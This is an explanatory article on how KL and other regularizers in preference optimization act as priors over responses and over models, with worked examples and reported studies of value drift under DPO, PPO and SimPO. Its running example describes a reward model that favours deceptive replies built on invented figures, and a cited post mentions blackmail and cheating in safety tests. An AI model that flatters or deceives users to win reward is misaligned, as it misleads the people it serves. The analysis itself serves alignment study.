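# Preference-Optimization Regularizers as Priors: Which Models Each One Favours

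## Preference data, reference models and priors

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons. A person or program picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. Most of these methods also keep the model close to a reference model, which is a frozen earlier version of itself. The regularizer is the part of the training objective that penalizes change from the reference model.

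People usually add a regularizer to keep training stable. But when there are few comparisons, many models fit all of them, and the regularizer also helps determine which one training produces. It therefore acts as a prior, a weighting of the candidate models that comes before the data. Basic probability is enough to work out which prior a regularizer corresponds to.

### Language models as distributions

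A language model takes in some text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce a response, a computer draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities along the way:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(end | x, y)

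Here x is the prompt, y is the response and y₁, y₂ and so on are its tokens. If the first token has probability 0.1 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.5, then a response starts with those two tokens 5% of the time. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over finite strings. During training, this distribution is called the policy, a term borrowed from reinforcement learning. By this definition, two networks with different internals are the same policy if they give every response the same probability.

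### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. Either a person or a model can do the marking. To train a small model to write favourable film reviews, Amini and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt, formed all six pairs and used a sentiment classifier to mark the more positive response in each pair as chosen.

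To learn from pairs one needs some account of how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is a close relative of the Elo ratings in chess. Each response has a numerical reward r(x, y), and the chance that one response beats another depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward lead of 1 gives a response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. A judge is therefore unlikely to choose a response with a much lower reward, but the probability is never zero, which allows for careless judgments.

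Predicted choices depend only on the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore changes no predicted choice, so even unlimited comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) treats this ambiguity formally. It is harmless because it doesn't affect which response to a given prompt is best, but the ambiguity that comes from having few comparisons is less benign.

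### Reward minus a penalty

Training a policy to maximize a reward fitted to the preference pairs tends to go wrong if nothing else constrains the policy. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), lists some of the results: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. Rafailov and colleagues explain that a fitted reward is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted to, and an unconstrained policy moves toward responses for which the reward means little. The policy may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

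Hence the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The expectation is over the prompts and the policy's own responses to them. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference model. Lambert calls this penalty the most popular regularizer in RLHF as of 2026. The reference model is most often the model after instruction tuning, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

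KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Draw responses from the policy, take for each the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, and average:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over y drawn from π, of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. If the reference model gives a response 1% of the time, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence from the reference of log(1 / 0.01), or 4.6 nats. A policy that gives it half the time, and keeps the other responses in their original proportions, has a divergence of 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.99), or about 1.6 nats, which is about a third as much. If the reference model already gives the response 90% of the time, a policy that always gives it has a divergence of only 0.1 nats.

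β converts nats into units of reward, so it sets how strong a preference must be to establish a behaviour that the reference model rarely shows. At β = 0.1, the 4.6 nats become a penalty of 0.46 units of reward, so switching to always giving the rare response is worthwhile if that response beats one of average reward about 61% of the time. At β = 1, it has to win 99% of the time.

Amini and colleagues trained a film-review model on 5,000 examples and measured a divergence of 6.76 nats from its reference model. A model would have the same divergence if it always gave one response to which the reference model assigned a probability of about 1 in 860. Practitioners can't compute the divergence exactly because there are infinitely many possible responses, so they estimate it from samples, and the estimates can be misleading. One widely used formula gave 6.28 on the same model, with a standard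 deviation of 2.54 when it used a single sample per prompt. Anyone judging a penalty's effect from a logged KL value should therefore check which formula produced it.

### The chain rule

Since a model builds a response token by token, its divergence from the reference model also comes apart by tokens. At each position there are two distributions over the next token, the policy's and the reference model's, and these have a KL divergence of their own. Add those up along a response, average over the policy's responses, and the result is exactly the KL divergence of whole responses:

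KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over y drawn from π, of Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y₍<t₎) )

where y₍<t₎ means the tokens before position t.

Suppose the reference model opens with "No" 10% of the time and follows "No" with "never" half the time, while the policy always writes "No never". The first token adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, and the second adds log 2, or 0.7 nats. The total is log 20, or 3.0 nats, the same as for any policy that always gives a response the reference model gives 5% of the time.

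This rule averages over text that the policy itself produces, so a change in what follows a given opening counts in proportion to how often the policy writes that opening. In the example, the policy never opens with "Yes", so what it would write after "Yes" could change completely without affecting the average.

Amini and colleagues computed the next-token divergence exactly at each position of a sampled response, instead of using a single log-ratio for the whole response. This reduced the standard deviation of their single-sample estimate from 0.16 to 0.11. They then trained 18 models with each kind of estimate, at values of beta between 0.01 and 0.1. The token-by-token estimate produced 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence. Both estimates are of the same penalty, so noise in the estimate evidently affects which model training produces.

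### The DPO loss

Fitting a reward and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips both steps and trains the policy on the pairs with this loss, averaged over the data:

−log σ( β log[ π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ] − β log[ π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ] )

Here y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective is the reference model reweighted by exp(reward / β). Solving for the reward gives β log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the prompt term and gives a probability for each observed choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Lambert works through the algebra line by line in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

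The quantity β log(π / π_ref) is the implicit reward of a response. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2. To raise the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred to 90% at β = 0.1, training has to make the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses differ by 22 nats. This multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 3.5 billion. A long response can spread the 22 nats over hundreds of tokens, so the change per token can be small.

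DPO includes the reference model and beta in its loss instead of adding a separate penalty term. This loss and the penalized objective share an optimum, but training on a finite set of pairs may not reach it.

### Five tosses of a coin

Someone tosses a coin five times and gets five heads. How often will the coin land heads in the long run?

The likelihood of a candidate answer is the probability it gives to the data. A fair coin lands heads five times in a row 3% of the time, a coin with a 90% chance of heads does so 59% of the time, and one that always lands heads does so every time. The last coin has the highest likelihood, but few people would believe that answer, because they know something about coins beyond these five tosses. A prior expresses that knowledge as a weight for each possible bias before any toss. Multiplying each weight by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total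 is one gives the posterior, which is the weights after seeing the data. The most probable candidate under the posterior is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

With a flat prior, which gives every bias the same weight, the MAP estimate of a coin's bias is heads divided by tosses, as an MIT OpenCourseWare probability lecture shows. Other convenient priors act like imaginary tosses added to the real ones. *MAP*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Yan, Piech and colleagues (2022), compares two people with opposite hunches. One starts from two imaginary heads and seven tails, the other from six heads and three tails, and both then see 58 heads in 100 real tosses. The table adds the five-toss case and two milder priors.

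| Prior, as imaginary tosses | MAP after 5 heads in 5 | MAP after 58 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (flat) | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 1 head, 1 tail | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 2 heads, 7 tails | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 6 heads, 3 tails | 0.79 | 0.59 |

After five tosses, the two priors give estimates that differ by 0.29, entirely because of the choice of prior. After a hundred tosses, the estimates are nearly the same.

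Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the MAP estimate is the candidate with the largest log-likelihood plus log-prior. An objective that subtracts a penalty from the fit to the data has the same form, with the penalty in place of the negative log-prior. In preference optimization, the candidates are policies, and preference pairs replace the tosses as data. The regularizer then gives a prior over models that assigns less weight to policies with larger penalties. This prior differs from the prior over responses, which is the reference model's output distribution.

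### What a few hundred pairs leave open

A dataset might contain 300 preference pairs about health questions, where each chosen response acknowledges that the answer is uncertain and each rejected one expresses false confidence. One policy that fits all 300 pairs expresses uncertainty about health and false confidence about everything else. Another expresses uncertainty wherever it is warranted. If the chosen responses also happen to be longer, a third policy just produces longer responses. These policies may be indistinguishable on the 300 prompts but respond differently to a question about a tax form.

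The labels on 300 preference pairs carry at most 300 bits of information. If a thousand other prompts each have two plausible responses, there are 2^1000 ways to answer them, all compatible with the pairs. A real network cannot vary its answers that freely, because what it learns on one prompt affects its answers to others, but the pairs don't determine how.

Lambert describes a case of this from outside preference data. Chu and colleagues trained models on a navigation task, either by imitation of worked examples or by reinforcement learning, and then tested them on a variant with relative directions instead of absolute ones. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on this variant from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation lowered it to 1.3%. Both methods had improved performance on the training task, so the difference would have been hard to predict from scores on that task.

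So something besides the data must determine which of the models that fit is chosen. Both an explicit regularizer and the training procedure can do this. Lambert reports a finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that reinforcement learning on a policy's own samples tends towards solutions near the starting model even without an explicit regularizer. Of the two, the regularizer is the one a developer can write down and adjust.

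Ideally, the prior would favour good models, but nobody has a formula for goodness, and if they did, they wouldn't need the preference pairs. The workable substitute is to favour models that stay close to one people already trust. The developer has tested this reference model, perhaps for months and on thousands of prompts that the pairs don't cover, and a policy that stays close to it keeps much of what those tests established. In support of this, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the amount a model forgot of its earlier tasks closely tracked its KL divergence from the starting model (R² = 0.96), even though they measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task.

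Staying close to the reference model also preserves its faults, though. Rafailov and colleagues note that a pretrained model imitates people of every sort, including those who are wrong. Their example is a misconception that half the population holds. A model should learn that people believe it, but should not assert it in half of its answers. If the reference model does assert it half the time, a policy that does the same incurs no penalty, while one that stops incurs a penalty of 0.7 nats on each such prompt.

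A small divergence doesn't guarantee a small harm either. Suppose one prompt in ten thousand is of a certain kind, and a policy learns to always answer those prompts with a dangerous response that the reference model gave 1% of the time. Its average divergence rises by less than 0.0005 nats. Amini and colleagues' film-review model diverged more than ten thousand times as much in learning to write positive reviews.

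## How to read the prior in a regularizer

People who call a regularizer a prior may mean a prior over responses, which the reference model supplies, or a prior over models, which the penalty defines. With the prior over responses, one can calculate how often a fully trained model will give each kind of reply under a given reward. When several policies fit the data, the prior over models helps predict which one training will favour.

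Suppose users ask a model what it thinks of their business plans. The reference model gives a flattering reply with probability 0.90, a candid one with probability 0.09, and a deceptive one, which supports its praise with invented market figures, with probability 0.01. Raters like candid replies somewhat better than flattering ones, but they like deceptive replies best because they can't check the figures. A reward model fitted to their ratings gives flattering replies a reward of 0, candid replies 1, and deceptive replies 2.

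### A prior over responses

For a single prompt, the standard objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where both sums run over all responses. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence if the numbers π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) added up to one. Call their total Z and divide each of them by it, which gives a proper distribution:

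π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy π appears only in the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the unique optimum. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives the result in this form, which also shows how far any other policy falls short. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) reaches the same optimum by calculus.

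For the business plans with β = 0.5, the calculation goes as follows.

| Reply | Reference probability | exp(r/β) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.90 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.426 |
| Candid | 0.09 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.315 |
| Deceptive | 0.01 | 54.6 | 0.546 | 0.259 |

The optimal policy still produces flattering replies more often than deceptive ones, even though deceptive replies have the highest reward, because the reference model favours flattery over deception by 90 to 1. Under the optimal policy, that ratio falls to 1.6 to 1, and deceptive replies are 26 times as common as under the reference model.

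The optimum is a mixture because the penalty on a reply grows as the reply becomes more common. At the optimum, reward minus β log(π/π_ref) is 0.37 for all three replies, so moving probability from one to another would not raise the score. A policy that always deceives would score −0.30, lower than the unchanged reference model's 0.11.

Raising β to 1 gives 74% flattery, 20% candour and 6% deception. Lowering it to 0.25 gives 3% flattery, 14% candour and 84% deception. No value of β brings candid replies above 32%, because a large β preserves the flattery and a small one makes deception dominant. A mostly candid model would require a different reward or reference model here.

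*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) points out that the KL penalty becomes infinite if the trained model gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference model, and no finite reward can offset that. Language models normally give every token some probability, however tiny, so a KL penalty discourages unwanted responses without ruling them out.

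### The argument that this is Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that the reweighting above is Bayes' rule. The unknown is the response, and the prior is the reference model's distribution. The evidence is the assumption that the response is optimal, which has probability exp(r/β) given that response. This is a valid probability only if rewards are zero or below, so we subtract 2 from each reward in the example, which doesn't change the optimum. The probability of being optimal is then 0.018 for a flattering reply, 0.135 for a candid one and 1 for a deceptive one. The prior favours flattery over deception by 90 to 1 and the evidence favours deception by 55 to 1, so the posterior favours flattery by 1.6 to 1, as in the table.

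The developer stipulates the evidence in this calculation, since nobody observes that a response is optimal. The stipulation sometimes has a natural meaning. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the optimum is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

Korbak and colleagues use this view to explain what the penalty is for. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every response. They call this distribution collapse. With the penalty, training becomes variational inference, which means finding the distribution closest to a Bayesian posterior among those a model can represent.

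They also argue that the divergence matters more to the method's success than the reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning degenerates without a KL penalty, while generative distributional control, which fits a target distribution directly and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to the penalized version. This empirical argument isn't conclusive, because comparable results from one method don't establish why the other works. The reweighting formula doesn't depend on this argument. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) develops the idea further and treats RLHF as a special case of matching a target distribution.

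This view helps developers distinguish a bad target from a failure to reach a good one. The 26% deception in the example is a fault of the target, so better optimization would only bring the model closer to that target. But Korbak and colleagues admit that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in Bai and colleagues' RLHF experiments.

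Fan (2026) gives the same account and extends it to supervised fine-tuning and to learning from examples in a prompt. Fan treats exp(r/β) as a pseudo-likelihood, so rescaling the reward changes the strength of the evidence. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so a value of β means little unless the reader knows the scale of the rewards.

In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu criticize the broader programme of treating reinforcement learning as inference. An agent has to consider how its actions affect what it will observe later, and they find that a popular version of the programme handles this badly. The criticism doesn't apply to the derivation above, which takes the reward for every response as given, but it partly applies to training, where a response's reward is known only after trying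 it.

### A prior over models

Suppose training minimizes the total loss on the preference pairs plus λD, where D is the penalty on a policy and λ is its coefficient. The term λD acts as a negative log-prior, so a policy's prior weight is exp(−λD). *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to another problem, calls the product of such a weight and exp(−total loss) a Gibbs posterior.

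With KL as the regularizer and λ = 1, a policy that always gives candid replies has a penalty of 2.41 nats and a weight of exp(−2.41), or 0.09. A policy that always deceives has a penalty of 4.61 nats and a weight of 0.01. These weights equal the reference model's probabilities for the two replies, which may be why people easily confuse the two meanings of "prior".

The prior over responses and the prior over models no longer agree when a policy mixes replies. A policy that deceives 2% of the time instead of the reference model's 1%, but otherwise keeps that model's proportions, has a penalty of only 0.004 nats. Its weight is 0.996, against 1 for the reference model. So the prior over responses gives deceptive replies little weight, while the prior over models gives a policy that deceives twice as often almost the same weight as the reference model.

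The penalty for a change depends on how improbable the new behaviour was, not on its moral weight. Suppose a long reply contains 40 harmless word choices, such as "but" or "however", and one option for each has probability 0.3 under the reference model, independently of the others. Making all 40 options certain incurs a penalty of 40 × log(1/0.3), or about 48 nats, more than ten times the penalty for making deception certain. Making just two of them certain incurs exactly the same penalty as candour, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and making four certain incurs a larger penalty than deception.

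That sum depends heavily on the choices being independent. If the 40 choices were British spellings, and the reference model wrote 30% of its replies in consistent British spelling, switching to it entirely would incur a total penalty of 1.2 nats. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern, so it is small when the reference model already produces the pattern as a unit. The same applies to values. Adopting a consistent persona that appears in 1% of replies incurs a penalty of 4.61 nats, however many separate opinions and habits come with it.

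Statisticians have deliberately built priors from KL divergence. An entropic prior gives a model the weight exp(−α KL(model ‖ initial guess)), multiplied by a volume element that accounts for how densely distinguishable models are packed around that model. Rodriguez, in *Entropic Priors for Discrete Probabilistic Networks and for Mixtures of Gaussians Models*, derives this prior as the one that makes data and parameters hardest to tell apart from unrelated quantities. The coefficient α is the number of virtual observations supporting the guess, like the imaginary coin tosses of the previous section, and does not depend on the number of real observations. *Entropic Priors* objects that this derivation leaves the space of virtual observations unspecified.

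Simpson, Rue and colleagues (2014), in *Penalising model component complexity*, start from a simple base model and define a distance from it, d = √(2 KL). Their "penalised complexity" prior falls off exponentially with d, at a constant rate. Taking the square root changes which departures count as large:

| Change from the reference model | KL, in nats | d = √(2 KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies rise from 1% to 2% | 0.004 | 0.09 |
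| Candour becomes certain | 2.41 | 2.19 |
| Deception becomes certain | 4.61 | 3.03 |
| 40 word choices become certain | 48.2 | 9.81 |

Measured in nats, the KL penalty for always deceiving is about 1,200 times the penalty for doubling the rate of deceptive replies. On the distance scale, it is 34 times as large. A developer who worries about small drifts in many values might therefore prefer to penalize the distance, because an ordinary KL penalty is almost flat close to the reference model.

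To choose the coefficient, Simpson and colleagues also have the user name a distance that would be surprisingly large and the prior probability of exceeding it. For example, putting 1% of the prior beyond the always-candid policy's distance of 2.19 requires a rate of log(100)/2.19, or about 2.1.

Robert and Rousseau (2016) reply to that paper in *Some comments about "Penalising model component complexity"*. They welcome the idea of a prior on the distance from a base model but find gaps in it. No automatic rule chooses the base model, so people have to. With more than one parameter, the distance also doesn't determine how to divide the prior among models that are equally far from the base. This second gap is large for language models, which have billions of parameters. For example, a model that is always candid and a model that makes two word choices certain are at exactly the same distance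 from the base.

### Working out what a penalty favours

To read the prior in an unfamiliar regularizer, it helps to settle four things before doing any arithmetic:

1. What the regularizer compares. It may be distributions over whole responses, distributions over the next token, or internal activations. A change that leaves the compared quantity alone costs nothing.
2. Where it samples the comparison, meaning which prompts it uses and whether the responses come from the policy, the reference model or a fixed dataset.
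3. How it measures distance. Besides the choice of divergence, this includes whether it adds up the differences along a response or averages them.
4. How the coefficient scales with the amount of data, and whether it changes during training.

In the standard objective, as *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) states it, the penalty compares whole responses, averages over the dataset's prompts and uses KL from the policy to the reference model. *Beyond Pairs* (2026), which trains on rankings of several responses, has a similar-looking penalty, but it averages log-ratios over the tokens of each response, so the same change in behaviour is penalized less in a longer response. Its coefficient also warms up and then decays to zero by the end of training. At that point every policy has the same prior weight, so if the model is still close to the reference,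 that is due to the path training took.

The scaling with data is easy to overlook because training code usually averages the loss over the pairs. Minimizing the average loss plus cD gives the same policy as minimizing the total loss plus cND, where N is the number of pairs. So λ = cN, and if c is fixed, the prior gets stronger in proportion to N.

This can rule out a change. A preference loss that starts at log 2 (about 0.69) per pair can fall by at most that much on average. If c = 0.2, making deception certain adds a penalty of 0.92 to the objective, which is more than the loss can fall however many pairs there are, although a partial shift may still lower the objective. At c = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46, and consistent pairs could outweigh it. Holding λ fixed, which means shrinking c as 1/N, lets the data eventually outweigh the prior.

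After that comes the cost of each change of interest. If a behaviour has probability q under the reference model, the cheapest way to raise it to p costs

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

nats on that prompt, and making it certain costs log(1/q). Estimating q takes a sample of the reference model's replies and some way of classifying them. A thousand replies will contain about ten examples of a behaviour with probability 0.01. If they contain none, q is probably below 0.003, and making the behaviour certain would cost at least 5.8 nats. It is worth doing the same for the changes one wants, since a penalty that makes deception expensive may make candour expensive too.

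### When the data do not separate two models

By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds of two models are their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. If both models give the data the same probability, that ratio is one and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Within a set of models that the data can't distinguish, the posterior therefore follows the prior however much data arrive, which is why Simpson and colleagues ask that a prior be sensible along any such set.

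Suppose that every preference pair rejects a flattering reply, and that the raters couldn't tell candid replies from deceptive ones. An always-candid policy and an always-deceptive policy then fit the data equally well. With λ = 1, the prior favours candour by exp(4.61 − 2.41), or 9 to 1, and ten thousand more such pairs would not change those odds. If λ is instead c times the number of pairs, the odds change as pairs are added, even though the extra pairs contain no information about deception. With c = 0.01, 300 pairs give λ = 3 and odds of 729 to 1, and 600 pairs give λ = 6 and odds of over 500,000 to 1.

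Training returns a single policy. Among policies that never flatter, the one with the lowest penalty is the reference model with flattery removed and everything else in its original proportions, which gives candid replies 90% of the time and deceptive ones 10%. Its penalty is log(1/0.10), or 2.30 nats, slightly less than the 2.41 for complete candour. So even though the penalty favours candour over deception by 9 to 1, its optimum has ten times as much deception as the reference model when the pairs only train the model to stop flattering. Preventing this requires pairs in which a candid reply is preferred to a deceptive one.

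### Whether a regularizer is really a prior

A sceptic could object that none of this is really Bayesian. A real prior loses its influence as data accumulate, which is why the two hunches about a coin nearly agreed after a hundred tosses. Beta's influence doesn't fade in this way. More preference pairs improve the estimate of the reward, but even if the rewards in the example were known perfectly, the optimal policy would still flatter 43% of the time.

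In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove that an update based on a loss gives a belief in the ordinary Bayesian sense only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends on the data alone. Otherwise the update gives a "decision posterior", a rule for choosing at random among actions, and the "prior" is a baseline rule that need not express anyone's beliefs. The scale of the loss must then be calibrated deliberately, because no probability model determines it.

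The prior over responses belongs in the second category. Each response is an action, the loss is minus the reward, and β sets the penalty for deviating from the baseline. This penalty should not shrink as preference pairs accumulate, because the pairs are not the evidence in that calculation. McAlinn and Takanashi also show that when randomized rules are ranked by expected utility alone, some single action is always at least as good as any mixture, which is distribution collapse again. Keeping a variety of responses requires some penalty for deviation. If that penalty must be additive across independent problems, KL is the only choice within a broad family of divergences.

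A prior over models can pass the stricter test. The Bradley-Terry loss is a negative log-likelihood, since the probabilities of the two possible labels on a pair add up to one. The total loss plus a penalty with fixed λ therefore corresponds to an ordinary posterior, and the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, wherever the data distinguish between models. The average loss plus a penalty with fixed c fails the test, because the prior it implies depends on how many pairs the developer collected.

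*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) argues that updating beliefs through a loss is valid and coherent without any likelihood. Statisticians who disagree would interpret the resulting weights differently but calculate the same favoured policy.

The objection from parametrization is that a MAP estimate is the peak of a density, and the peak can move when the parametrization changes. With a flat prior and five heads in five tosses, the MAP estimate of the coin's bias was 1.00. If one describes the same coin by the logarithm of its odds and keeps the same beliefs, the peak moves to a bias of 0.86. A prior over networks would seem to be arbitrary in the same way.

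A penalty on outputs favours the same policy however the network is parameterized, because the loss and the KL divergence depend only on the probabilities that the policy gives to responses. Reading exp(−λD) as a density does depend on the parameterization, and an entropic prior includes a volume element to correct for this. Without a volume element, the weights exp(−λD) can be used to compare two specified policies, but they can't be added up to give the probability that training will produce a deceptive model.

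Fan says that practical RLHF algorithms optimize approximations of the objective and need not reach its optimum. The risk of falling short grows with the distance between the reference model and the optimum. In the example, a thousand replies drawn from the reference model and reweighted towards the optimum at β = 0.5 are equivalent to about 125 independent draws from the optimum. At β = 0.25 they are equivalent to only 14, because nearly all the weight falls on a handful of deceptive replies. In experiments on Qwen3 models, Fan found that different training methods made nearly identical updates when the sampled responses covered the target well, and different updates when they didn't.

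The network may also be unable to represent the optimum. Zhang notes that two losses with the same unrestricted optimum can then lead to different policies. In an extreme case, the model can only give one kind of reply. In the example, such a model would score best by always flattering (−0.05, against −0.20 for candour), even though flattery has the lowest reward.

The prior describes what the objective favours, but training adds other influences. A developer can use the formula for the optimum to check how large they are. At the optimum, the implicit rewards β log(π/π_ref) of any two responses to the same prompt differ by exactly as much as their rewards do, so the developer can compute both differences for a few hundred pairs of responses and compare them. If the reward model scores a candid reply 1 unit above a flattering one but their implicit rewards differ by only 0.3, training has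 stopped well short of the optimum on that prompt, and the trained model is more flattering than the objective alone would make it.

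## Choosing the reference model

A policy that copies the reference model has a penalty of zero, and a policy with any other values is penalized, so the choice of reference model can matter more than the choice of β. In the business-plan example, no value of β gave candid replies more than 32% of the time. If we swap the reference model's probabilities for flattery and candour, so that it is candid 90% of the time and flattering 9%, then with the same rewards and β = 0.5, the optimal policy is candid about 91% of the time, deceptive 7.5% and flattering 1%.

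The reference model is usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model to imitate example responses to instructions. With this choice, only that model's values go unpenalized.

### Where the reference model's values come from

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when a model acquires its values by asking it contentious questions, such as whether to stop immigration, throughout training. The 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, came from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments by hand and found 92% agreement.

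In one study, researchers fine-tuned pretrained Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two public datasets, neither designed to teach views on immigration. WildChat consists of real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca of synthetic instructions and responses. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers by 0.38. The share was close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Alpaca raised the neutral share by 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. The datasets lean the same way, since 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations are neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples are supportive.

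In a set of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. A model fine-tuned on WildChat may therefore look even-handed because it has learned to decline. If that model is then used as the reference, the regularizer won't penalize declining but may penalize a balanced answer.

A second case comes from much larger models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 Google DeepMind post by Engels and colleagues, compares versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning with the production models, which also went through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions scored similarly on moral dilemmas, refusals of harmless and harmful requests, cheating in a programming task, and 50,000 prompts from real users. The post warns against extending this result to other model families or future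 Geminis. The comparison also doesn't show why the later stages changed so little, since either a strong penalty or training data with little to do with safety would have that effect.

Google DeepMind's follow-up post *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing bad examples from a model's fine-tuning data often works surprisingly badly as a way to fix its values. The post examines three traits that persist despite filtering, including blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. A developer who filters the data should therefore test the resulting model before using it as a reference.

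### What ordinary preference pairs change

Bhatia and colleagues continued training their fine-tuned models on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using about 61,000 pairs from each. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and SimPO. PPO maximizes the standard KL-penalized objective by reinforcement learning. SimPO has no reference model and trains the policy to make the chosen response's average log-probability per token exceed the rejected one's by a set margin.

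The researchers conclude that preference training caused little or no drift in values, which fairly describes most of their results, but not all. On UltraFeedback, support for abortion rose by 0.05 to 0.11 depending on the method, while support for action on climate change rose by 0.01 with DPO, 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO.

They think the changes were small because the pairs contain little information about values. In most pairs in both datasets, the chosen and rejected responses had nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style, such as tone or length. The choice between policies with different values then depends mostly on the prior.

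### Pairs with opposed values

To test this explanation, the researchers built pairs of responses that do differ in values. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. They trained some models with the supporting responses marked as chosen and others with the opposing ones. The table gives the changes in stance on immigration for Llama-3-3B fine-tuned on WildChat.

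| Chosen responses | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | PPO | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Supportive | DPO | +0.53 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| Supportive | SimPO | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| Opposing | PPO | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| Opposing | DPO | −0.06 | −0.40 | +0.46 |
| Opposing | SimPO | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

The main text of *Value Drifts* labels the 0.46 as a change in support, but the full results in its appendix show that it is the rise in opposition.

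Preference training can change a model's values when the preference pairs are about values, and the size of the change depends heavily on the method. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small changes to its KL penalty, and found larger changes when they reduced the penalty's coefficient. The comparison with DPO is less clear because they trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times that of the other two methods, so some of its extra drift may come from larger steps. A smaller β also led to less drift in their DPO runs, even though it allows the optimum to lie further from the reference model. This is possible because training on finite data need not reach the optimum.

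They also conclude that DPO amplifies stances the supervised model already takes, and only partly teaches it new ones. Their results for Qwen-3-4B fit this conclusion. On 9 of the 11 topics, training on supportive responses raised support more than training on opposing responses raised opposition. For Llama-3-3B, the same was true on only 5 topics. On abortion, where that model had been neutral at least 86% of the time, DPO raised opposition by 0.90 with one set of labels and support by 0.84 with the other. Starting from a neutral reference model evidently does little to stop training from moving the model in either direction.

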